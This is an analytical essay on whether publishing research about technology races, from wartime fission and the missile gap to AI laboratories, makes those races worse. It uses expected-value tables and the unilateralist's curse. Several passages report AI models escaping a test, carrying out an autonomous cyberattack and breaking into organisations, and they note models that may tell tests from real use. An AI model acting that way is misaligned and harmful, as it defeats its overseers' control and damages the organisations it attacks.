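Fission papers contained physics that a bomb-maker could use, whereas strategic research is more often an argument about what a rival might do. Its closest counterpart in this history is the letter that Szilard and Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in August 1939. The letter alerted him to the possibility of nuclear weapons, which both men feared Germany would build first.

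Roosevelt responded to the letter by setting up a government committee, but it was weak. American spending was about $15 million over the next three years and more than a hundred times that over the following three. Ord traces the increase to a British report on the bomb, which the head of the American committee had filed away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, a physicist in the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had replied, and he and the American physicist Ernest Lawrence then pressed for action in Washington. MIRI also finds that the committee does not appear to have caused the acceleration.

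A stronger case is the memorandum that Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, wrote in March 1940. They estimated how much uranium a bomb would need and explained how one could work. They sent it secretly to the British government, which set up a committee to pursue the idea. Popp and colleagues say the greatest obstacle to a German bomb was the lack of such a document, because without one the authorities had no basis for spending large sums. So a few days of analysis by two people can start a programme. But the effect was not an accident, because Frisch and Peierls wanted the government to act.

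Both the British and American programmes began largely from fear of a German bomb, but Germany was not building one. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* quotes Einstein as saying later that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. Overestimating a rival can raise the risk in race models too.

Better research on Germany might have corrected the mistake. During the war, German physicists published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays in open journals, including work by several people any bomb project would have needed. Peierls studied these journals for the first few years of the war and concluded that Germany had no crash programme. Popp and colleagues think the Americans probably never studied them systematically. Oppenheimer, who ran the American bomb laboratory, noticed one revealing paper in 1944 but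 warned that it could be a deliberate deception. By then the American project had too much momentum to stop. Peierls's survey could have slowed the race, but there is no sign that it did.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. That year, American policymakers began to worry that the Soviet programme had overtaken their own, according to *Closing the Missile Gap*, a history written for the CIA (Parkinson and Potter, 1975). But by 1961 the United States had about 40 ICBMs and the Soviet Union had four.

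The inflated numbers came from intelligence services. Licklider, in *The Missile Gap Controversy*, traces the dispute to estimates that the Soviet Union might have more operational ICBMs than the United States between 1960 and 1964. According to Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, Air Force analysts thought there could be hundreds of Soviet missiles, while CIA analysts thought there were no more than a dozen. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence but made more accurate estimates because they started from different assumptions.

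The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* blames much of the error on people carelessly treating estimates of how many missiles the Soviet Union could deploy in future as estimates of how many it probably would. Even the press had better figures for existing missiles. During the dispute, Time's *The Coming Missile Gap* reported that the United States had three operational ICBMs and the Soviet Union perhaps ten, which was too few to matter. But the article's title and the public alarm were both about future missiles.

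President Eisenhower's political opponents used the estimates against him, arguing that a Soviet lead in missiles would leave the United States unable to deter an attack. According to the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, John F. Kennedy, who succeeded Eisenhower in 1961, later suggested on tape that Eisenhower's own administration had promoted the idea of a missile gap, along with generals and Democrats.

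Strategic analysts at RAND, which then worked mainly for the Air Force, had studied whether American bombers could survive a surprise attack. Shapley (2013) describes this work as definitive in *promise and power deborah shapley part 1*, an extract from a biography of Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara. The work convinced Kennedy and McNamara that the bombers, which made up most of the American force, were vulnerable.

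An invented example shows how this finding made the wrong count more frightening. Suppose the United States keeps its bombers at 50 bases and an attacker needs two missiles to destroy each base. The Soviet Union could destroy every base with 150 missiles and have 50 left, but with four missiles it could destroy only two bases, and bombers from the other 48 could retaliate. The analysis of the bases is correct either way, but it justifies a rush to build missiles only if the count is also correct.

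Kennedy and McNamara knew RAND's work and came into office looking for quick ways to close the supposed missile gap, so the research meets the conditions on timing, readers and changed plans. But the Soviet test, the official estimates and an election campaign would probably have caused a missile scare even without the research. It most likely made the scare more serious, and nobody can say how many missiles the United States would have built otherwise. The same research could also have made the rivalry safer. A government that learns its bombers are vulnerable can spread them over more bases, which makes a surprise attack less tempting without adding weapons.

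Secrecy kept many of RAND's own analysts from learning the true number of Soviet ICBMs. Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst who was working at the Pentagon, told The Real News Network that someone there had shown him a new estimate of four. He did not have the clearance to see it. Only a handful of people at RAND did, and he could not tell the others because they would all have lost their access. Secrecy about fission was meant to keep useful knowledge from an enemy, whereas secrecy about the missile estimate kept a reassuring fact from people who advised on how dangerous the enemy was.

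Officials were also slow to accept the correction. According to a history on the website Weapons and Warfare, early evidence of Soviet weakness had no immediate effect because it clashed so sharply with what analysts expected. The official estimate did not fall until September 1961, when it dropped from between 140 and 200 missiles to between 10 and 25, which was still too high.

### Whether a warning helped to start AI laboratories

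Some people think that writing about the dangers of AI encouraged readers to build it. The usual example is Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which warned that a superintelligence could be impossible to control. A reader who became convinced that someone would build one, and that most developers would be careless, might decide that he had better build it himself. In the subtraction model, the book would have raised his enmity towards every other team.

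The dates rule out part of the claim. DeepMind began in 2010, four years before the book appeared, so the book can't have caused its founding. Earlier writing about the same danger might have caused it, but that would be a claim about other authors. OpenAI began in December 2015, after the book appeared, which is consistent with the claim.

The founders' own statements are the obvious source for the rest of the evidence, though they need careful reading. A founder who recommends the book has probably read it, but he might have gone into AI without it. A founder who says years later that fear of dangerous AI led him to start the company may be telling the truth, but the story also makes his company look responsible. The best evidence would be a letter from before the founding that explains what the book changed for him, preferably one written to someone he had no need to impress.

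There were other reasons to start an AI laboratory in 2015. Machine learning had been improving quickly for several years, and Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, which gave anyone who distrusted Google a reason to want a competitor. Investors and engineers could see the commercial possibilities without reading the book. It could still have affected who founded the laboratory or what they said it was for. No founder's statement given here settles whether the book caused OpenAI to be founded, so the claim that it did remains a plausible suspicion.

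If it did, the effect on the race would still need a separate argument. In the race models, one more laboratory usually increases the danger, but a founder who had read the book might take more precautions than whoever would have started a similar company a year later.

### An essay and a proposed Manhattan Project

Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, an essay urging the United States to stay ahead in AI, in June 2024. Five months later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program". This timing is consistent with the essay having influenced the recommendation. The essay was also widely read, and *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, a 2026 issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, calls it viral.

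The resemblance between the essay and the Commission's recommendation is weak evidence that the essay influenced it. People were already making the comparison with the Manhattan Project, and Altman had reportedly used it with intelligence officials in 2017. The Commission also had its own reasons to look for bold proposals, since it exists to advise Congress about competition with China. Stronger evidence would be a citation in the Commission's report, a commissioner's account of how the recommendation got there, or a draft from before June that lacked it.

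The Commission also can't start a programme. To show that the essay sped up the race through this route, someone would have to trace the recommendation to a law, a budget or a company's plans. Even then, the effect would be intended, because Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to hurry. The essay would have caused accidental harm only if it had an effect he didn't want, for example if Chinese officials read it and began a race they would otherwise have avoided.

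An essay like this can also influence investors. Aschenbrenner founded an AI-focused hedge fund named after the essay. The Center for AI Safety reports that the fund sold most of its stocks to another hedge fund, Citadel, after significant losses. Those losses don't show whether the essay affected AI development. Nor do the fund's purchases on their own, because a company gets no new money when a fund buys its existing shares from another investor. The essay would have had a more direct effect if it had persuaded people to buy newly issued shares or pay for data centres.

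### Calls to slow down

Research on races might also persuade people to slow down, and any claim that it has done so should meet the same four conditions. On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to the Center for AI Safety, the letter warns that some companies may be close to fully automating AI research, which could let capabilities advance too quickly for people to oversee. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a deliberate pace.

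The letter's reasoning resembles that of a race model. It says competitive pressure makes it hard for any one company or country to slow down, since its rivals could take the lead. Everyone would therefore have to slow down together and have some way to verify that the others were doing so. But people who work at these companies see that pressure every day and could reach the same conclusion without reading any academic papers.

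The letter's signatories worried that rivals would race ahead if one developer slowed down. Rivals don't speed up in Gan's baseline model, or in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model if the developer's commitment is convincing. The signatories may have disagreed with these models, or doubted that any firm could make a convincing commitment, but they don't seem to have taken their premise from the models, which counts slightly against a direct influence.

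The letter also had an obvious cause other than research. On 16 July the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed an autonomous cyberattack, and days later OpenAI said that its own models had escaped from a test and carried it out. Anthropic then found that its models had broken into three organisations. Events like these could have prompted a call for slower development even if nobody had published a model of an AI race. Research might still have shaped what the letter proposed, such as its emphasis on verification. Its drafters could say where that idea came from, and early drafts could show whether it was there before the attack.

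Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also called for pacing in a September 2026 essay. Similar questions apply to the essay, such as whether it cites any race research and whether he had changed his mind after reading some. There is no evidence here that either call depended on such research. Both came after years of public discussion of AI races, so the research may have influenced them indirectly, but such a diffuse influence would be very hard to prove.

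### Cases that leave no record

These cases are a poor sample because all of them are famous. Historians rarely write about a paper that no official read, or about a race that never began because an author kept quiet.

Known cases can overstate how often research makes a race worse, because a government that speeds up leaves budgets, buildings and weapons for historians to study, while one that decides not to may leave only the minutes of a meeting. Suppose researchers publish 1,000 papers about a race, of which four make it worse, six make it calmer and the rest have no effect. If historians notice all four harmful papers but only one of the helpful ones, 80% of the known cases are harmful, even though only 0.4% of all the papers were.

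The record can also understate harm. A company's head of strategy may read a report, cut the time for testing and never mention the report to anyone. If 16 more of the 1,000 papers did harm in this way, the true rate would be 2%, five times the rate historians could see. Unrecorded harm of this kind is especially likely in an AI race, because companies keep their plans private and have little reason to admit that they reduced testing after reading about a rival.

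Historians of the German programme know who read the neptunium paper, and how little followed from it, because an American army unit captured about 400 secret German reports. Nobody has comparable files from today's AI companies or the Chinese government, so a lack of proven cases among them is weak evidence that the harm is rare.

A research institute could get better evidence by choosing which papers to study before knowing their effects. It might take every paper on AI races it released in one year, write down which decisions each could affect, and interview officials and company staff three years later about what they had read. Some people would forget and others would refuse to say. But the sample would include papers that had no effect, which historians miss when they start from a crisis and work backwards.

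Withheld papers need their own record. An institute could keep a dated, private list of the findings it decided not to publish, and check each year whether someone else had published them and what happened next. For Turner's paper on plutonium, this check would have shown that German scientists had the idea within about two months and did almost nothing with it.

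## Weighing the possible harm against the benefit

An author has to decide whether to publish even though historians can't tell her how often papers like hers do harm. A rough estimate will show her which of her guesses the decision depends on, though she will still have to make the decision herself.

### Estimating both sides

The analyst who found that Birch is only three months behind Alder fears that her paper will lead Alder to cut its tests, but hopes it will lead governments to agree on testing rules. For each outcome, she can multiply her estimate of the chance that the paper causes it by the resulting change in risk. All the figures in this table are invented, and each chance assumes that the steps above it have happened.

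| Step | Harm: Alder cuts its tests | Benefit: governments adopt rules |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with influence over the decision reads the estimate | 60% | 50% |
| That person believes it and didn't already know | 25% | 40% |
| The new belief changes the decision | 33% | 50% |
| Chance that all three happen | 5% | 10% |
| Effect on the risk of disaster if they do | Adds 0.1 percentage points | Removes 0.2 points |
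| Expected effect | Adds 0.005 points | Removes 0.020 points |

Publishing therefore lowers the risk by an expected 0.015 points, or about one chance in 6,700.

Now suppose that Alder's board is about to set its testing schedule and has asked for everything written about Birch, while no government is considering rules. The analyst might put the chance of a speed-up at 30% and the chance of a safeguard at 2%. With the same effects on risk, the same finding now has an expected harm of 0.030 points and an expected benefit of 0.004 because its readers' circumstances are different. The net loss is 0.026 points.

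In the first case the benefit is four times the harm, so a single input would have to be wrong by a factor of four to cancel the gain. For example, the chance of a speed-up would have to be 20%, or the safeguard would have to remove only 0.05 points. The analyst should check most carefully whichever input could plausibly be that wrong. If she trusts her effect sizes to within a factor of two but thinks the chance of a speed-up could be from 5% to 30%, she should find out what Alder's managers already believe. Two inputs that are each wrong by a factor of two in the unfavourable direction would also cancel the gain.

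Errors of this size are easy to make. In April 2026 a reporter asked researchers at METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, how likely AI was to begin rapidly improving itself that year. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a reprint of the New York Times report, their answers ranged from less than 1% to around 10%. They differed this much even though they work together and know the same data.

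Leaving out a possible outcome can distort the result more than getting a figure wrong. Suppose an analyst calculates that an estimate would bring a net gain of 0.015 points, but overlooks a 1% chance that it persuades a government to start a crash programme, which would add 2 points of risk. Including that chance raises the expected harm by 0.020 points and turns the gain into a loss of 0.005. The analyst should therefore go through every route to harm before calculating, and look as carefully for benefits she has missed.

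### If someone else would publish it soon

Suppose the effects in the table build up evenly over two years and assume that nobody else would publish the finding in that time. If another group would publish after six months, the analyst's paper makes a difference for only a quarter of the period. The gain in the first case shrinks from 0.015 points to just under 0.004, and the loss in the second from 0.026 to 0.0065. Early rediscovery makes the decision less important, but publishing in the second case would still do more harm than good.

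The answer can change if one side has a deadline. Suppose Alder will sign a two-year testing contract next month. The paper could then do its full harm of 0.005 points before the other group publishes, while the benefit falls to a quarter of 0.020, or 0.005, leaving no net gain. If instead governments meet next month, the benefit stays at 0.020 and the harm falls to about 0.001.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, advise researchers to disregard the prospect that another group will soon publish, and suggest asking instead what decision one would want the whole field to make. This prevents a situation in which four groups hold the same harmful finding, each reasons that its own paper will hardly matter because the others will publish, and all four publish. In the estimate, rediscovery made the loss of 0.026 small enough for an author to prefer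 the credit for being first, but never turned it into a gain.

Shevlane and Dafoe take into account what readers could discover for themselves. If Alder's staff have already measured Birch's progress, Alder learns nothing new from the paper, whatever other academics do.

### How people used one measurement

METR is best known for a chart of how long a task AI systems can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. METR has only about 30 staff, but The Star reports that AI researchers and Wall Street investors study the chart closely and that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to beat each other's scores. Optimists cite it as evidence that AGI is near, while people worried about safety see it as a sign of approaching catastrophe. It also reaches people who advise governments. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, calls it a key reference for the International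 AI Safety Report, a large review of the science of AI capabilities and risks.

*Measuring is not enough anymore*, a 2026 essay by someone who built one of METR's test tasks, argues that the chart probably increases the risk. The essay quotes two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia, who cited METR when they called the performance of AI agents the "one exponential curve to bet on". Its author thinks that investors and AI companies gain more from the chart than the public does, because anyone who uses AI every day already has a fair idea of what it can do.

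The Sequoia quotation is good evidence that investors read the chart and believed it. It doesn't show that they invested more because of it, since large sums were already going into AI. A commenter also points out that the chart appeared in March 2025, too late to have affected several of the models on it. The essay's author concedes that governments seem to learn from such evidence and is unsure of the overall effect. An analyst filling in the table could use this case to justify a high chance that influential people read a striking measurement, but it would be little help in estimating the chance that the measurement changes what they do.

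She also has to predict how people will interpret her result. One of the chart's main creators, writing for METR (2026), says that many people overstate how precise the measurements are and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support. For example, the chart is easily misread as showing how long an AI system can work independently.

### The case for publishing what AI can do

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, encouraged the work of ARC Evals, the team that later became METR. His *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) argues that publishing this information greatly reduces the risk from AI, even if it also attracts investment. He guesses that the benefits are five to ten times the harm from faster progress.

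Much of Christiano's case is about the danger of underestimating what AI models can do. A developer that underrates its model will protect it poorly, because the right level of security depends on how much damage a thief could do with the model. Even a careful developer can fail if it wrongly assumes that a model can't tell a test from real use. Governments tend to act when they see dangerous capabilities. He thinks a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent.

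He expects little harm because the people pushing hardest for progress already know what their models can do, and shortages of computing power and trained scientists already hold them back. Publication mostly informs outsiders. He also thinks that faster progress now can slow progress later by using up the easy improvements. For AI agents built from language models, he guesses that speeding up progress by one day now slows it by half a day later. He thinks a later day is worth about twice as much to safety researchers because they will be able to study failures in more powerful systems.

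On those figures, the acceleration does no net harm, since 0.5 × 2 = 1. But he considers anything from 0 to 0.9 days reasonable. At 0.2 days, the net loss is equivalent to 0.6 of a day, and at 0.9 the net gain is 0.8. He puts the figure for more or better computing hardware well below zero, so if a report led investors to pay for more chips, the harm might not be offset in this way.

Christiano calls his ratio a wild guess and says that his post isn't a complete or convincing argument. He expected agents built from language models to become about as useful as people before they seriously gamed their objectives. The models that escaped from OpenAI's test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face are evidence against this. His point that publication mostly informs outsiders is less reassuring now that the outsiders include investors who can pay for faster development.

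His claim that there is no safe default still seems right. An author who withholds a measurement may leave a government unprepared, and that is as much a consequence of her decision as a faster race would be if she published the measurement.

ARC Evals had to make such a decision in 2023. The creator of Auto-GPT, an early program that let a language model pursue a goal on its own, had told the team that a description of ARC Evals' tests inspired him. *Managing risks of our own work* says that a similar project would probably have appeared soon anyway, partly because developers had independently built a comparable tool, LangChain, before the tests became public. This is an unusually clear case of safety research prompting someone to build a program, but the research probably made little difference to whether such a program would appear.

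The team largely agreed with Christiano, though with less confidence, and its best guess was that a full report on its agents would reduce the risk. But some people who reviewed a draft had serious concerns, so the team removed the complete transcripts and the more detailed accounts of what the agents did well and badly. This was a reasonable choice, since the team had limited confidence in its estimate and could still release the material later.

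ARC Evals' *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee* also sets a general standard for the team, which accepts responsibility for imposing risks only if they are small compared with those from AI developers and bring commensurate benefits. The comparison with developers is a weak test because it becomes easier to pass as developers grow more reckless. The requirement for commensurate benefits therefore has to be the main limit on the risks the team imposes.

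### Making rivals more evenly matched

Christiano sees faster progress as the harm of publication. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom considers that effect fairly weak and worries more that openness would narrow the gaps between competitors. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, so more of them will be near the front.

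Suppose a developer has built a powerful AI and needs six more months to make it controllable. If it leads by a year, it can finish that work and stay ahead, but if it leads by only three months, like Alder, it would have to let a rival overtake it. Bostrom adds that a close race also makes it hard to use a safety method that reduces performance, such as one that makes the AI run a hundred times slower.

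He reaches different conclusions about different kinds of openness, and most of them have a rough counterpart in strategic research.

| What a developer shares | Bostrom's view | Closest strategic work |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms and source code | Harmful late in a race, less so early on | A study of which inputs bring the most progress |
| Safety techniques | Good, if little else leaks out with them | A method for checking that a rival is keeping an agreement |
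| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed, because they help society prepare but may intensify a race | A capability ranking or a forecast |
| Goals and governance | Generally welcome, because they can build trust | A study of what a government or company is trying to achieve |

The last row suggests that evidence about a rival's intentions deserves more attention than authors usually give it. If Chinese plans do focus on spreading AI through the economy, publishing evidence of this could lower enmity without helping anyone build AI faster. Publishing evidence that a rival was racing would raise enmity instead, so Bostrom's view applies best to goals that outsiders would find acceptable.

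Bostrom thinks that sharing algorithms does less harm while advanced AI is far away, because they would spread anyway before the final stage of the race. Some strategic findings also become less important over time. A three-month gap measured this year is weak evidence of who will lead in five years. But the idea that the winner will dominate everyone else stays relevant, so an author can't assume that an early paper is harmless. Fewer people now think advanced AI is far away. METR's president, Chris Painter, told the New York Times in April 2026 that this was the first year in which it felt as if AI research might be automated within the year.

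### Whether anyone can act on the warning

Researchers who publish a description of a danger usually hope that someone will fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe compare how well this works in different fields. A software company that learns of a flaw can often correct it within weeks and send the update to every user automatically. Attackers might have found the flaw anyway, so publication usually helps defenders more than attackers, at least once the company has had time to prepare.

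Other flaws are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Publishing in the 1960s how to enrich uranium would have been worse still, since knowing how to design a centrifuge doesn't help anyone protect themselves from a nuclear attack.

Publication therefore favours defenders most when attackers already have the knowledge or can't use it, while defenders lack it and have a cheap remedy they can spread quickly. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that, in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research would not favour defenders. AI can exploit ordinary habits that people can't easily give up, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone.

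The paper covers deliberate misuse of technology and leaves out wider effects such as military instability. But an appendix suggests that its framework could also cover people who do harm because they put other goals ahead of a known risk, which describes Alder's managers fairly well.

Researchers can assess what readers already know in much the same way for strategic research, but they need more care in assessing who can use the knowledge. Shevlane and Dafoe expect a finding to matter most to people who could apply it but couldn't discover it themselves. For a technical result, this excludes anyone without the necessary skills or computers, but an official needs no training to act on the news that Birch is three months behind. Leading developers have their own analysts, so a strategic finding may have its largest effect on officials, investors and smaller companies.

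The division of readers into attackers and defenders does not apply well to research on AI races. Alder's managers could respond to the same estimate by cutting tests or by supporting rules, and no one can classify them beforehand as attackers or defenders. It works better to list the decisions readers might make, as the table did, than to list good and bad readers.

Remedies for a race are also slow, because an agreement to be careful needs the consent of the competitors it would restrain. Another warning that racing is dangerous may add little if officials have heard it many times and have no agreement to sign. A paper is much more likely to do good if it gives them something they can use, such as a way to check compliance with a limit on computing power without exposing secrets.

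*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks of cooperating in four areas of safety research, including the risk of improving a rival's AI or revealing sensitive information. It finds that verification, meaning ways to check claims about AI, and shared protocols may be particularly suitable for cooperation. It doesn't assess the specific benefits of each area, so it helps estimate only the possible harm.

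### Testing a questionnaire on the treaty report

Some researchers have tried to make this kind of thinking routine. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, offer a sheet of 15 questions for authors of technical safety papers. (An x-risk, or existential risk, is one that could permanently curtail humanity's potential.)

In the first eight questions, authors explain how their work would make advanced AI safer. They describe the dangers it addresses, the indirect causes it affects and a future situation in which it could save many lives. They also say whether the result rests on strong assumptions, depends on human reliability or would reduce performance so much that competitive pressure might stop developers using it. In the next six, they assess whether the work improves safety more than it improves AI in general, and for one of these they describe a way in which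 it could bring a catastrophe closer. In the last question, they can raise any other doubts.

*A Treaty Before 2030*, the invented report on limiting computing power, shows how well these questions would work for strategic research.

| Harmful feature of the report | Closest question on the sheet | Would it expose the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| A scenario in which the winner disables its rival's missiles | How could the work hasten a catastrophe? | Only if the authors already suspect it |
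| A chart that divides progress by cause | Does the work help research on efficiency or scalability? | Probably |
| A summary that calls smaller models safe | None | No |
| Details of a data centre's weak points | How could the work hasten a catastrophe? | Probably, if the authors imagine a hostile reader |
| An appendix whose result depends on the chosen payoffs | Do the findings rest on strong assumptions? | Yes |
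| A title with a date that may pass quietly | None | No |

The sheet's biggest gaps concern harms that depend on how people read a paper. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn elsewhere that safety work could create a false sense of security, but none of the sheet's questions covers this. They also recommend measuring a method's effect on both safety and general capabilities, which works for software but has no equivalent for a treaty proposal. These limits arise from using the sheet for something it wasn't designed to do.

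A version for strategic research could keep the question about hastening a catastrophe but make it more specific. It could ask authors to name the reader who could do the most damage, the next decision that reader faces, and the sentence that reader would quote in a meeting. For the treaty report, these might be a company's head of policy, a pending decision about how much to test small models, and the sentence in the summary that calls those models safe.

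A questionnaire can become a formality. In the comments below *[Link and commentary] The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, a forum post about Shevlane and Dafoe's paper, one reader worried that such frameworks might replace original thought with box-ticking. The post's author replied that even box-ticking could be an improvement if people would otherwise hardly think about the risks. Both could be right, because a questionnaire may prompt a busy author to consider the risks but lead a careful one to stop thinking too soon.

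### Mistakes in both directions

One argument for keeping strategic research private is that good work gives dangerous readers ideas and bad work confuses everyone. But bad work is more likely to stay bad if nobody outside the group can check it. Bostrom suggests that developers can deceive themselves about safety more easily than about capabilities, because objective feedback on safety is scarcer. Researchers who model races or propose treaties get even less feedback, since they may wait decades to learn whether they were right.

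METR's experience shows how outside scrutiny can help. In January 2026 the AI researcher Nathan Witkin published a severe critique of the methods behind its chart, and the same month one of the chart's creators set out its limitations. METR had also run a trial in which software developers were 19% slower with AI tools, though they thought they were about 20% faster. In a follow-up, it estimated that the tools now probably made developers about 20% faster. If METR had shown the first result only to a few officials, they might have kept relying on it.

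Withholding a paper can also deprive people of a warning. In the first case in the table, withholding the estimate gives up an expected 0.015-point reduction in the risk of disaster. An institute that withheld ten such papers would give up about 0.15 points, if the effects added together. Nobody would blame the institute, because nobody could point to the rules that governments would have adopted if the papers had been published.

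The effect on trust is harder to quantify. If an institute publishes only the findings that support a treaty, and officials later discover what it kept back, they may stop believing what it published. Secrecy also makes it harder for people without connections to learn the subject or correct those who already work in it. Releasing part of a finding can avoid some of these harms.

Authors also have reasons to overrate the benefits of their work. They usually choose a project because they believe in it, and publication brings them credit while other people bear much of the risk. Christiano acknowledges that it may look suspicious that all his arguments support the same conclusion, but replies that he supported the evaluation work because he already thought its benefits far outweighed its harms. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that he judged the benefits correctly, and an author who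 decides alone has nobody to catch such a mistake.

It helps to apply the same standard to both columns of the table. If an author dismisses a harm because executives rarely read academic papers, she shouldn't count on ministers reading them to produce a benefit. She should also be able to name the decision each benefit depends on, such as a bill before a committee, as precisely as she names Alder's testing schedule. If she can't name one for "raising awareness", its figure should probably be much lower than 10%.

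The analyst can then check how overconfident she could be before her conclusion changes. If she has overrated the chance of a safeguard by a factor of two, publishing still removes 0.010 points of expected risk and adds 0.005. If she has overrated it by a factor of five, publishing does slightly more harm than good.

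## Having the decision checked by other people

An author working alone can recheck her figures, but she cannot check an assumption she has never thought to question. Withholding a finding may also achieve nothing if other researchers have it too, because any one of them can publish it. The one who does will tend to be the one who most overestimates the value of publishing it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016).

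### How a careful group makes a careless decision

Suppose that releasing a finding would do harm, so its true worth is −1. Several researchers each estimate this worth, and their errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A researcher favours release if her estimate is above zero, which means she has overestimated the worth by more than 1. This happens 16% of the time.

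One researcher therefore judges correctly 84% of the time. But the chance that ten researchers all judge correctly is 0.84¹⁰, or about 18%, so there is an 82% chance that at least one of them publishes. With four researchers, that chance is about 50%. Nobody in the example is selfish or biased towards publishing, and the average of their estimates would probably be close to the truth, but publication depends on the highest estimate. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to an auction, where the bidder who most overestimates the item's value often wins.

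The size of the problem depends on how harmful the finding is.

| True worth of release | Chance that one researcher favours it | Chance that at least one of ten does | Expected loss with ten researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 31% | 98% | 0.49 |
| −1 | 16% | 82% | 0.82 |
| −2 | 2% | 21% | 0.41 |
| −3 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.04 |

The last column is the harm multiplied by the chance that it happens. The curse does the most damage with moderately harmful findings, because hardly anyone mistakes a terrible finding for a safe one, and releasing a slightly harmful one does little damage. A group with little time for review should therefore review the findings that sensible people would disagree about.

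Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as a real example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* then pieced the mechanism together and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

Another example is the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that fission could produce a chain reaction and at first told nobody. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues credit him with triggering the British bomb project, but that account seems too simple given the role of Frisch and Peierls's memorandum. The case still shows how a guess about a rival can lead someone to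 reveal a technical secret.

Joliot's team fits the model less well because it worried about losing credit and funding, while everyone in the model acts for the common good. Competition for credit makes a harmful release even more likely.

### Correcting for the curse

The most obvious remedy is for researchers to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. But they may not know who else has the finding, and they may disagree about whether to share it at all. If the analyst sends her estimate of Birch's progress to ten institutes to ask whether she should publish it, she has already partly published it.

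A researcher can also correct her own estimate without talking to anyone. She asks what release would be worth if everyone else with the finding had decided against it, because her choice makes a difference only in that case. Their decisions would be evidence that her estimate is too optimistic, so she should publish only if it is well above zero. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the threshold by assuming that the true worth of findings varies around zero as widely as researchers' errors do. The threshold for each researcher is 0.54 when two have the finding and 1 when four do.

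If four researchers all use the threshold of 1, the chance that they release a finding worth −1 falls from 50% to 9%, but a finding worth +1 stays unpublished 6% of the time, instead of almost never. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that people are wrong to think the curse affects all agents, however they reason. The post is right in theory, but Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do the calculation, partly because the value of a real decision is seldom a single number.

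The remaining remedy is for researchers to follow a rule about who decides, even if they disagree with the result. The rule can be arbitrary. For example, if only the tallest researcher may publish, the group makes mistakes no more often than one person would. The table compares this rule with others for a group of five.

| Rule for five researchers | Chance of releasing a finding worth −1 | Chance of withholding a finding worth +1 |
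|---|---|---|
| Anyone can publish | 58% | Under 0.1% |
| The tallest decides | 16% | 16% |
| The majority decides | 3% | 3% |
| They act on the average of their estimates | 1% | 1% |
| Anyone can block publication | Under 0.1% | 58% |

Under the last rule, the curse works in reverse, because the most pessimistic person decides. Bostrom and colleagues give the United Nations Security Council veto as an example. *The Heckler’s Veto Is Also Subject to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, another LessWrong post, applies the point to boards that review drafts before publication, if any one member can block a draft. A commenter replies that such a board can vote instead. On these figures, voting would cut the rate at which the board wrongly withholds findings from 58% to 3%.

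Researchers who can't hold a vote on whether to publish a finding can each imagine the result, and publish only if they think most of the people able to release it would be in favour. People tend to overestimate how many others agree with them, but Bostrom and colleagues expect the rule to help anyway, as long as those who are unusually optimistic about publishing realise that they are.

It is also unclear who should have a vote. If only people who know the finding can vote, anyone who judged the question too dangerous to study is excluded. For example, a vote among institutes that have measured Birch's progress would exclude an institute that decided never to measure it, and so would be biased towards publishing.

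All these figures hold only if people make independent mistakes, which is unlikely among researchers who read the same papers and attend the same workshops. If half of the variance in each person's error comes from assumptions the whole group shares, five people who act on the average of their estimates would release the harmful finding 10% of the time, not 1%. Adding 95 more people with the same assumptions would only lower this to 8%. Adding one outsider instead, whose errors are independent of theirs, would lower it to 7%.

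### When the lone dissenter is right

Daniel Ellsberg, the RAND analyst who couldn't tell his colleagues how few missiles the Soviet Union had, later leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought leaking them would do no good, so if Ellsberg had imagined a vote among them, he would have kept quiet.

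Bostrom and colleagues raise this case against their own proposal. They suggest that the imagined vote could include outsiders, many of whom would have wanted the information. They also suspect that people remember the successes of acting alone better than the failures. And if scholars in the past were too deferential, the unilateralist's curse may have done some good by offsetting that deference. Science now rewards originality, so scientists may need less of that correction.

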